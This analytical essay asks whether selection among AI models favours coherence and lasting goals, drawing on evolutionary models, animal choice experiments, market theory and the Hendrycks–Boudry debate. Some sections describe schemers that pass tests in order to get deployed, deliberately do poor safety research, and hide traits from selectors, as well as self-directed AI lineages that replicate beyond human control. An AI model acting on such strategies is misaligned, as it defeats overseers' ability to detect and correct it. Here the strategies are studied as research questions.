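Suppose candidate models are scored out of 100 for success and for coherence, with standard deviations of 5 points for success and 10 for coherence. Each extra point of success raises relative fitness by 2%, and coherence has no direct effect on fitness, so b₁ = 0.02 and b₂ = 0. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.4, their covariance is 0.4 × 5 × 10 = 20, and average coherence rises by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 points. If the correlation is −0.4, average coherence falls by the same amount.

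| How the traits vary among candidates | Change in success | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Together (covariance 20) | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Independently (covariance 0) | +0.5 | 0 |
| Inversely (covariance −20) | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Inversely, but coherence itself adds 0.5% per point | +0.4 | +0.1 |

In the last row, customers reward coherence itself, perhaps because reversals raise their bills even when the work gets done. This reward is just large enough to outweigh the inverse relation. If it were below 0.4% per point, coherence would still fall, even though every customer preferred more of it.

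Coherence could be positively or negatively correlated with success. On long tasks with a fixed number of steps, less consistent candidates will fail more often because they use up steps reversing themselves, so the correlation will be positive. But if success means that users approve of each answer, an assistant that always agrees with them may score well while constantly contradicting itself. The correlation could also change during development, from positive among checkpoints graded on long coding tasks to negative among finished products that compete for users' approval.

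The effect of selection on coherence depends on how coherence and success covary among the variants that somebody actually chooses between. A comparison of large models with small ones may show that coherence and success rise together, but it is weak evidence about a company's choice between two checkpoints of the same size. Because developers redesign models so heavily, a relation that holds in one generation may not hold in the next.

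### When selection favours inconsistent choices

In the cases discussed so far, inconsistency has been at best harmless in itself. But Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, describe an environment in which a lineage whose members choose at random grows fastest.

In their example, animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny generations only valley nests produce offspring, and in rainy generations floods destroy the valley nests and only plateau nests succeed. Suppose 70% of generations are sunny and a successful nest yields two offspring. Each animal inherits a probability f of choosing the valley. An animal that wants as many offspring as possible should always choose the valley, where a nest yields 1.4 offspring on average, compared with 0.6 on the plateau.

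But the weather is the same for the whole lineage. In a large lineage a fraction f of the animals will be in the valley, so the lineage's size changes by a factor of 2f in a sunny generation and 2(1 − f) in a rainy one. These factors multiply over time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the long-run growth rate per generation is

g(f) = 0.7 ln(2f) + 0.3 ln(2(1 − f)).

The slope of g is 0.7/f − 0.3/(1 − f). It is zero when 0.7(1 − f) = 0.3f, which gives f = 0.7. The slope is positive below this value and negative above it, so the fastest-growing lineage chooses the valley 70% of the time.

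| Chance of choosing the valley | Factor in sun | Factor in rain | Average factor | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.16 | +8.6% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.32 | −6.9% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.40 | Extinct at the first rain |

The lineage at 90% has a higher average than the one at 70%, but it shrinks. Over ten generations, seven sunny and three rainy, 100 animals become 228 at 70% and 49 at 90%.

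Brennan and Lo ran a simulation with sun in 75% of generations, three offspring per successful nest and ten animals of each type at the start. The lineage that always chose the valley led for 13 generations and reached almost 16 million members, then died out in generation 14. By generation 25, the lineage that chose the valley 75% of the time had about 174 million members, and the one that chose it 90% of the time had 7 million. Someone who saw only the first 13 generations would have concluded that selection favours consistency.

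A single animal in the winning lineage looks incoherent by the definitions of decision theory, because it chooses differently at different times when facing the same choice under the same odds. If it strictly preferred letting a weighted coin choose between the nests to having either nest for certain, it would violate the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of a better and a worse option ranks below the better one.

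The lineage as a whole is coherent, however. It divides itself between the nests in the way that maximises the expected logarithm of its size, so an observer can describe it as an expected utility maximiser. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao link this result to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much money to stake on each outcome of a repeated bet. A gambler who follows the rule makes the same 70–30 division on purpose. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley apply similar reasoning to the question of which investors survive in markets. The coherence belongs to whatever grows, which here is the lineage. An experimenter who asked an AI model the same question a hundred times and got a 70–30 split would call the model inconsistent, although the split might suit the model family well.

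How far this carries over to AI depends on two conditions. The first is that the risk must be shared. If each nest had its own weather, the lineage that always chose the valley would grow by a factor of 1.4 in every generation and outgrow the others. Copies of one AI model do share weights and infrastructure, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once.

The other condition is that failure must be severe. Suppose a nest in the wrong place still yields x offspring. By Brennan and Lo's general formula, the best f is then (1.4 − 0.3x)/(2 − x). That is 83% at x = 0.5, and once x reaches about 0.86, always choosing the valley is best. A wrong choice of date library makes a task more expensive but doesn't wipe out every copy of the model, so the example does little to weaken the case for consistency in ordinary product work. The example matters more for choices that put a whole model family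 at risk.

### Mixtures of aligned and self-directed behaviour

Lo and Zhao's coevolution paper applies the model to such risks. It divides an AI lineage into instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs a copy of the AI model. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate itself. In a fraction p of generations, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure hits all instances at once. Instances then need restoring, and humans try to restore the aligned ones.

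In the simplest case humans never misidentify an instance, AI systems cannot restore themselves, and humans offer no other rewards. If a fraction f of instances is aligned, only that fraction recovers from a shock, and growth in a normal generation is lower by a factor of 1 − fc. Apart from constants, the long-run growth rate is

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − fc),

which is highest at f = p/c (or at 1, if p/c is larger). With shocks in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, selection favours a lineage that is aligned 20% of the time. The aligned behaviour works as insurance, and the lineage buys only as much as the risk justifies.

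The mixture is fragile. With the same numbers, complete self-direction replaces it if humans identify aligned instances less than about 86% of the time, or if the lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as humans can. Selection favours full alignment if humans also reward aligned instances in normal times, by enough to offset the disadvantage of being aligned. If they help aligned and self-directed instances equally, selection favours complete self-direction, however much humans benefit from the service.

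Mixing also depends on the instances choosing independently. If all the instances in a lineage act together, some can no longer insure the others, and selection favours either full alignment or full self-direction. With shocks at 2%, a cost of 10% and perfect identification, it favours full self-direction once the lineage's capacity to restore itself exceeds about 0.6% of the human capacity. Coordination among copies would therefore make a model family's behaviour more uniform, but would not by itself make it better for people.

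These are conditions within a model, not forecasts. Lo and Zhao have no data from which to estimate how often such shocks occur, and they note that the model leaves out the companies that build and deploy AI, through which real selection passes. "Aligned" here describes what an instance does, not what it is trying to achieve. In simulations of the period after direct human control ends, the median time for the population to come close to its final mixture was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, so the observed behaviour would mostly reflect the earlier controls for a long time.

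### Different motivations that pass the same tests

The models above describe behaviour without explaining what produces it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains behaviour through cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training, or the developers, to strengthen or keep it. Some patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result. A motivation can be as narrow as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one, so an AI can have motivations without being goal-directed in the usual sense.

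Several quite different motivations can earn the highest possible score in training:

- A reward-seeker does what the grader rewards because it wants the reward.
- A schemer wants something else, such as power in the distant future, and does what the grader rewards so that it will stay in use.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motivations and habits that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour.

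*Models don't get reward* gives a small example of the problem, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. Rewarding a model for reaching the coin strengthens "move towards the coin" and "always move right" equally, and the two behaviours score the same until someone moves the coin.

Birch 2 might have stopped reversing itself because it pursues reward or future influence, or because it picked up separate habits of keeping the first date library and the first database layout. If the tests involve only dates and databases, it would look equally coherent in each case. If it has only the separate habits, it may start reversing itself again when it faces a new kind of decision, such as choosing a payment provider.

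Training can favour broad motivations over habits when a model meets new kinds of task. If the model has no habit for a task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens whatever general motivation led it to do so. Language models similarly learn general patterns as well as memorising particular texts. Simplicity may also favour general motivations, since one can replace many habits. However, habits are faster and need less reasoning, and developers may use so few kinds of grading that a separate motivation for each is enough.

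Pressure from customers might be weak here, based on the speed calculation. Suppose 5% of a customer's tasks involve decisions that the habits do not cover, and each of those tasks costs $4 extra. The average extra cost is 20 cents on a $10 task, or 2%. If that gave a more general rival a 2% growth advantage, the rival would need 222 generations to go from 10% of the market to 90%. Training on the new tasks could remove the difference much sooner, but it might do so by adding one more habit to the bundle.

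Behavioural selection should make models more coherent within a task, because reversals that add steps or cause failures lower the score. Training and testing therefore push against them on the kinds of task that developers and customers use. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concludes that competitive pressure favours coherent behaviour in training, evaluation and deployment, but does not require developers to build AIs that are coherent in general. Longer tasks would expose a wider range of behaviour to this pressure. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, notes that current AIs "kind of fall apart in very long contexts", which leaves much incoherence for selection to reduce.

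The prediction is much weaker for long-term goals. A schemer, which has a long-term goal, and a kludge, which may not, can both pass the developer's tests. Which one the developer gets depends on how training starts, what it makes easy to learn and how varied the tasks are. Further testing doesn't necessarily help. Developers can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, and a reward-seeker that accepts reveals itself. But a competent schemer would refuse because it wants to be deployed, so the test could leave schemers as a larger share of the remaining models. Schemers also have disadvantages. They may sacrifice performance for their real aim, for instance by deliberately doing poor safety research, or mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught.

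The difference between these motivations shows up after release, when a model encounters opportunities that no test contained. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that a model's motivations may also change at that stage. AIs that reflect on their aims, keep memories and pass ideas to one another could acquire goals through something like human culture, including goals that neither training scores nor customers' choices would have selected. The paper suggests that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations.

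## What animals, people and markets show

Commercial AI models have gone through at most a handful of generations. Animals have reproduced under selection for hundreds of millions of years, and firms and investors have lost money to better-run rivals for centuries. If selection reliably makes agents consistent, it has had plenty of time to do so in animals and markets.

### Animals choosing between pairs of options

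Researchers usually offer an animal three options, two at a time, and check whether its choices form a ranking. In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir gave honeybees artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how deep a bee had to reach for it. Some of the bees made intransitive choices, meaning the choices did not form a ranking.

Gray jays, which store food for the winter, do something similar. In an Ontario park, twelve jays could hop into either of two wire tubes to fetch raisins. Going further in presumably felt more dangerous, since a bird deep in a tube cannot easily escape a predator. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options.

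| Options | Average share of choices for the nearer food |
|---|---|
| One raisin at 28 cm, or two at 42 cm | 71% |
| Two raisins at 42 cm, or three at 56 cm | 82% |
| One raisin at 28 cm, or three at 56 cm | 48% |

All twelve jays chose one raisin over two that were further away, and two over three that were further still, more than half the time. A jay with a fixed ranking should then have preferred the one raisin to the three, but no jay clearly did. Three of the jays leaned towards the three raisins, but not significantly once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. So the jays' preferences were not transitive, but they did not form a firm cycle either. Perhaps the jays took the nearer food unless the further pile was much bigger, and two extra raisins were about enough to make up for the distance.

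A choice can also depend on an option the organism hardly ever takes. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney tested *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that is a single cell with no brain (National Geographic, *brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*). They offered starved moulds a food the moulds liked a lot and one they liked less, then added a third they liked even less. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, the moulds then chose the best food much more often than before. The mould's choices between pairs of foods formed a ranking, so pairwise tests alone would have missed this effect.

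Fruit flies provide the best evidence of consistency. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) put single males with two females from different inbred lines and recorded which female mated. They tested all 45 pairings of ten lines, with at least ten males per pairing. Ten lines make 120 groups of three. If the preferred line in each pairing were random, about 30 of these groups would form a cycle, in which line A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers found about six cycles in each of two runs with one strain of male, and about one with an unrelated strain.

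However, each male chose only once, so this ranking describes the males as a population. It also partly reflects the females' behaviour, since females that accepted males sooner were mated more often. The evidence that the ranking benefits males is weaker. Preferred females produced more offspring only when Arbuthnott and colleagues excluded one very fertile but unattractive line. After they corrected for how readily females mated, the remaining preferences were unrelated to the number of offspring.

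Other species show the same mixture. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards that differed in volume or in probability. The rewards differed in only one respect at a time, whereas the bees and jays had to weigh food against effort or danger. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a cycle in a nematode worm, which preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. But the experimenters had adjusted the doses until they found a combination that reliably produced a cycle. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the same species behaves as if it were maximising utility when it chooses between bacteria to eat. That experiment also varied the amounts on offer, which makes it a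 stricter test than a set of pairwise choices.

Cyclic preferences seem to be rare. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* calls violations of transitivity "relatively scarce" in the data on both humans and animals. They may be more common when little is at stake. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey called Ada made several cyclic choices among foods when she was full, and the monkeys chose more consistently when hungry. Hunger might make mistakes matter more and so encourage care, or it might turn near-ties into clear preferences.

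### When choosing in circles helps an animal survive

Animals might choose inconsistently because consistency would require more brainpower than its benefits justify. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and their colleagues propose a different explanation: a rule that maximises an animal's survival can produce intransitive choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer published an example in 2007, which Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig repeat, with its numbers, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*

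An animal in winter can hold up to 40 units of energy. It burns one unit per period and starves at zero. Each period, it feeds at one of the available patches, where it finds either two units or nothing.

| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

With reserves anywhere between 15 and 38 units, the best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

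C beats B because it has more food and the same danger. The other two choices depend on what the animal could do in an emergency. At patch A its reserves are as likely to fall as to rise, so sooner or later it will need to feed somewhere better. Suppose it is down to 15 units and feeds only at a patch where it finds food with probability p. If there were no upper limit on reserves, its chance of ever starving would be

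((1 − p) ÷ p)¹⁵.

For B this is (0.45 ÷ 0.55)¹⁵, or about 5%. For C it is (0.25 ÷ 0.75)¹⁵, or about 1 in 14 million. An animal that has A and C can therefore feed safely at A and move to C if its reserves run low. An animal that has only A and B cannot rely on B once its reserves run low, so it has to build them up at B while it still has some. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, describe the unchosen patch as a form of insurance. The insurance works only if the patches available now will still be there later.

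Arkes and colleagues conclude that an animal would be worse off here if it insisted on transitivity. They are right about its choices between patches. But the animal has one stable aim throughout, and it could rank complete policies for where to feed at every level of reserves without any cycle. Fawcett and colleagues similarly note that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off decisions, which can include a single decision about which rule to follow for life.

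An animal's choices can violate transitivity even if its reserves don't change. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that this can happen when an animal maximises its rate of food intake, if current options indicate what will be available soon and some foods take longer to handle than others. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a developer who renovates one house at a time. Each house takes a different length of time to renovate, so whether to buy one depends on which others are likely to be for sale when the work is done.

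The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), sees nothing anomalous in this, because there are really more than three options. Eating A when C may soon appear is a different option from eating A when B may soon appear. This resembles Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function, but the biologists fix the animal's aim in advance. Their theory therefore predicts when cycles should appear (at reserves of 15 to 38 units, for example, but not above), and an experiment could prove it wrong. Latty suggests training animals on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities. Fawcett and colleagues expect such biases to be stronger in species that live on short-lived, clumped food, such as fruit, than in grazers.

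The theory shows that intransitive choice can be adaptive, but without such tests we don't know whether the jays' choices were. The choices may also have a simpler explanation, such as differences in hunger. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that animals have to learn about their options by experience, which often changes their condition. An animal that has just spent an hour learning about a poor source of food may be hungrier than one that has learned about a rich source, and the two may choose differently for that reason alone.

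The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson explain when evolution does favour expected utility maximisation. Much depends on whether individuals face a risk separately or together, as in Brennan and Lo's example of the nesting animals. Suppose an animal can either have 2.2 offspring for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 4. If each animal's gamble is independent, a large population of gamblers multiplies by the average, 2.5, each generation and outgrows the cautious type. If one event decides the outcome for all the gamblers, they multiply by √(1 × 4) = 2 per generation in the long run, and the cautious type outgrows them.

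When animals face only independent risks, selection favours those that maximise their expected number of offspring. When they face both independent and shared risks, selection favours those that accept the independent gamble and refuse the shared one, even though both gambles give the individual animal the same odds. No utility function over an animal's own number of offspring fits both choices.

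### What inconsistency has cost people

Psychologists have documented many inconsistencies in human choice, and Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that these cause harm. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, none of which showed a person being exploited repeatedly. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, four of which tested whether a reversal cost anyone money.

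In a typical reversal, a woman prefers lottery ticket A, which offers a good chance of a small prize, to ticket B, which offers a small chance of a large one. But she says the lowest price she would accept is $3 for A and $5 for B. A trader can sell her B for $5, exchange it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3. She has then lost $2 and holds no ticket.

In the four experiments, people learned quickly. In one, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of such trades, and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing. In the fourth, the number of reversals was already low and did not drop, but their average cost fell by 39%.

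This quick correction did not involve selection. The same people changed their behaviour after they saw what it cost them, which is the first of Grace's three routes to coherence. An exploiter also made the cost obvious, and experiments without one have had mixed results. Reversals dropped substantially over five rounds of one auction but did not diminish over six rounds of another experiment with real money.

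Arkes and colleagues found no better evidence for other kinds of inconsistency. They looked at 200 publications on choices that change when someone adds an irrelevant option, and none showed that the inconsistency left anyone worse off. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The researchers who replied proposed ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought one was worth a closer look. In that study, people bet as though two things together were more probable than one of them alone, but the bets were hypothetical.

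They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for harm does not show that there is none. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and others may have found none and not published. The searches were also better suited to finding exploitation than waste like Birch's, since a study of such waste might never mention money pumps or preference reversals.

Two other results in the review bear more directly on selection. One study asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, to estimate several probabilities about prostate cancer screening. The consistency of a person's estimates with one another had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Selecting these people for accuracy would not have made the group more consistent. The other study gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility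 theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not, though consistent people might well do better on a different set of problems.

### What markets reward

Economists long used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. They argued that managers may not know how to do this, but firms that fail to do it will disappear. Armen Alchian made a more careful argument in 1950, quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007): "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm can succeed whatever the reasoning behind its profit, and however much more it could have earned. Alchian compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Similarly, Birch could reverse itself four times per task and still thrive if every rival reversed itself five times.

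Aiming for maximum profit does not guarantee survival either. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm keeps a limited cash reserve and pays out the rest, so a run of losses will almost certainly exhaust the reserve eventually. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that were not maximising profit.

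For investors, there is a theorem. It assumes complete markets, in which people can buy or sell a claim on every possible future event, such as a ticket that pays $1 if next year is dry. Blume and Easley show that in such a market, as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, a trader's survival depends on two things. One is the accuracy of the trader's beliefs. The other is the trader's discount factor, the weight given to consumption next year relative to this year. Attitudes to risk make no difference. In the simplest case, where each year's weather is independent of the last, each trader has a survival index:

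ln(discount factor) − Σ p ln(p ÷ q),

where p is the true probability of each kind of weather, q is the probability the trader assigns to it, and the sum runs over all kinds of weather. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market eventually lose their whole share of wealth.

Suppose 70% of years are sunny.

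| Trader | Believed chance of sun | Discount factor | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Ben | 50% | 0.90 | −0.188 |
| Cleo | 50% | 0.99 | −0.092 |

If only Ana and Ben trade, Ben's wealth shrinks relative to Ana's by about 8% a year on average, because he sells her claims on sunny years too cheaply and pays too much for claims on rainy ones. But if Cleo joins them, she ends up with all the wealth. Her beliefs are as bad as Ben's, but she saves so much more than Ana that her wealth grows faster.

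All three traders are coherent, including the two who go broke. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) assumes that traders maximise expected utility, so its theorem covers selection among coherent agents and gives no reason to expect a market to remove incoherent ones. When Blume and Easley drop that assumption and let traders follow any rule for saving and investing, the market selects whichever rule makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest. A coherent trader follows that rule if they are patient, have correct beliefs and maximise the expected logarithm of consumption. But other coherent traders can lose to traders whose rules no rational trader would use.

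The result can fail altogether in incomplete markets, where some claims are not for sale. If over-optimistic traders push up the price of an asset, a trader with correct beliefs may reasonably spend more now and save less. This is the best choice by the trader's own standards, which don't put accumulating wealth first. But survival in the market depends on accumulating wealth, so the trader disappears while the optimists survive.

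Bales's example of company boards involves plainer inconsistency. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to expand a business, leave it alone or sell it.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Expand | Leave alone | Sell |
| Yusuf | Leave alone | Sell | Expand |
| Zoe | Sell | Expand | Leave alone |

By two votes to one, the board prefers expanding to leaving the business alone, leaving it alone to selling, and selling to expanding. The board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's are consistent. Yet companies with boards survive in markets where waste puts them at a disadvantage. One likely reason is that boards seldom vote on every pair of options and, having decided to expand, rarely reopen the question the next week. A rule against revisiting decisions prevents most of the waste without removing the cycle. The example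 therefore counts against the idea that competition removes inconsistent preferences, but competition could still remove Birch's kind of constant reversal.

### From animals and markets to AI models

An inconsistency that persists in jays or worms has survived an enormous number of generations, so it probably does them little harm, helps them in some way or is very hard to remove. An inconsistency in an AI model after five or six releases may remain only because nobody has fixed it yet. Persistent incoherence in animals is therefore a reason to doubt that selection ever removes it all, but incoherence in today's models is a much weaker reason.

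The comparison with markets depends on how fast agents learn from one another. Blume and Easley leave such learning out of their models, partly because trading in big financial markets happens much faster. They contrast these markets with housing in Ithaca, New York, where people may learn from each other faster than houses sell. AI products look more like the Ithaca housing market, because a company can study a rival's methods many times before its next major release. Copying and redesign should therefore matter more, relative to losses and bankruptcies, than they do among traders.

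Selection can also be stronger in AI development than customers' behaviour would suggest, because developers can measure small differences. Suppose two candidate models do equally good work, but one takes detours that add 20 cents to the average cost of a task, and the cost of a task has a standard deviation of $5. A customer would not notice. A developer who ran about 10,000 tasks on each candidate would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and could drop the more expensive candidate the same day. But this requires the developer to measure cost per task, and it may instead measure something else, such as how much users like the answers.

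The animal experiments are also a warning about how to test models. Latty suggests that some animals look irrational because experimenters offer two foods at once, whereas in the wild an animal would normally find one and decide whether to keep looking. Similarly, a model might choose a cautious tool when it has a powerful one to fall back on, and a bolder tool when it doesn't. A questionnaire that offered the tools in pairs could therefore show a cycle in the model's preferences that does no harm in real work.

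Being consistent also takes a lot of computation. Arkes and colleagues point out that comparing every pair among n beliefs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for a thousand beliefs. A cycle in preferences involves at least three options, and a thousand options make about 166 million groups of three. Computers can check more combinations than birds can, but no developer will pay to check them all if customers never meet most of them. It costs far less to have an assistant record which date library it chose and read the note before choosing again. If selection favours whatever saves money, it should favour the note well before it favours a complete and consistent set of preferences.

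## Whether AI development resembles natural selection

A jay that feeds in the wrong place may starve, and a trader with bad beliefs goes broke, without anyone choosing that outcome. People do choose which AI models get successors, and researchers disagree about how much that difference matters. Most of their dispute is about whether AI systems will become selfish. Each position also has implications for coherence and goals, but researchers seldom spell them out.

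### Competition between companies and militaries

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may come to dominate AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, supports the first by applying Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies want different agents for different jobs, so models will vary. Successors will resemble their predecessors even when a company trains them from scratch, because it reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Some designs will spread faster than others, since firms imitate whatever succeeds. Microsoft, for example, replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same technology as Google's Chrome.

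Hendrycks expects companies to delegate work to AI because it costs less than human labour. He predicts that once an agent has gone months without needing correction, companies will stop checking it. Then they will give it vaguer instructions, such as to run a new marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire people. He expects companies that hold back to lose to their competitors.

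Coherence would matter most once people stop checking the work. A manager can leave Alder alone for a week, but somebody has to check whether Birch has changed libraries again. If that supervision costs more than the $4 Birch wastes on each task, the pressure for consistency is stronger than one would estimate from customers' bills.

AI systems could become selfish in the way Hendrycks predicts without having any lasting goals. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. One example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. An AI that takes over a worker's job also often counts as selfish under this definition.

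Hendrycks also argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform one told never to break it, because the first has more options. Both agents can have stable preferences. But if "never" means that no gain could make up for even a tiny risk of breaking the law, the stricter agent violates the continuity axiom, while an agent that weighs the fine against the profit satisfies it. On this one axiom, the competition Hendrycks describes would push agents towards expected utility maximisation, even though the stricter agent wastes nothing by its own standards.

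The economist Tyler Cowen found the argument too loose for so extreme a conclusion. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for an actual model that includes two factors. First, people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doubts that most people want ruthless assistants, since they don't look for ruthless employees. Second, people can offer an AI terms that reward good work, as employers do, and stop investing in one that shirks. Harris and Lo and Zhao have since built formal models in which humans control some of the resources.

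Cowen's two ingredients, pleasing users and incentive contracts, apply to different kinds of AI. An AI can please its users without having stable preferences, but an incentive contract works only on an agent that wants the payment and will still want it when it arrives. If people ever manage AIs mainly by contract, those AIs will already have something like lasting goals.

### Domesticated models

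Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this reveals much about the resulting systems. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This also met the conditions, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which nobody guides.

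They make the difference more precise using the idea of a Darwinian space, from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. A Darwinian space places evolving populations along several dimensions, so a process can be more or less Darwinian.

| Dimension | Clearly Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with rare errors | Perfect for copied weights, much lower for a retrained successor |
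| Separate reproductive line | Yes, as with egg and sperm cells | Largely: customers' copies leave no successors, while the company's development line does |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Similar designs do about equally well | Smooth for small changes in weights, less so for redesigns |
| Dependence of success on the individual's own traits | Strong | Partial, since price and marketing also matter |
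| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | Predecessors, rivals and published research |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large |
| Direction of variation | None | Engineers choose most changes |
| Direction of selection | None | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Boudry and Friederich leave some of these placements open, including how much variation will come from copying errors and how much from design. They think the most important difference is direction, and that the direction of selection matters more than the direction of variation. Even if every change were random, the people choosing among the results would determine what the population became.

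Copying between companies also weakens the link between a model's success and its influence on later models. If every rival copied Alder's method, models across the industry could become more coherent while market shares hardly changed.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI models meet that definition because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select the AI systems that are best at killing.

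Competition between breeders does not necessarily undermine this control. Airlines and aircraft makers compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. However, the comparison depends on failures being visible. Plane crashes are widely reported, and Birch's customers can read their bills, but buyers cannot react to a goal that has not yet affected a model's behaviour.

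Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this problem and answer that breeders have always worked without fully understanding what they were changing. For most of history they knew nothing about genes, and a breeding experiment could go wrong, as when potato plants turned poisonous after a dormant gene became active again. Similarly, a developer who selects for success on long tasks might also get a correlated trait that nobody intended, and learn about it only later.

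A model might also understand how people select it and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is circular, since a model would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. They also say that a Darwinian account of deception must show selfishness building up gradually over many generations without developers noticing. That requirement suits a theory about where selfish goals come from, but it doesn't address a scheming model that training happens to produce and that passes every test. Selection would not remove that model's goal, even though it didn't create it.

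### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

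Tierra is a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes how parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites. An ecosystem like this requires little goal-directedness, because the programs get copied because of what they do and don't need to represent any outcome. Boudry and Friederich agree that many generations of truly Darwinian competition among more complex agents would produce animal-like agency, including resistance to being switched off. Evidence from jays and nematodes suggests that even this would not guarantee transitive preferences.

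Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI coding agents. It picks an agent from the archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises. Because the agents write code, a better agent can also be better at improving agents. Boudry objects that people chose the tests and so still determine which agents have offspring.

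Boudry is right about the tests, but the distinction between the breeder and the system being bred is less clear when an AI proposes the changes. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao describe such improvement as partly "a decision made by the system undergoing evolution". Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by a far-sighted AI would not be blind either, so it need not favour selfishness. But the selecting AI's goals would then matter far more. If it cared about some outcome beyond its current task, it would have a reason to build successors that also cared about that outcome.

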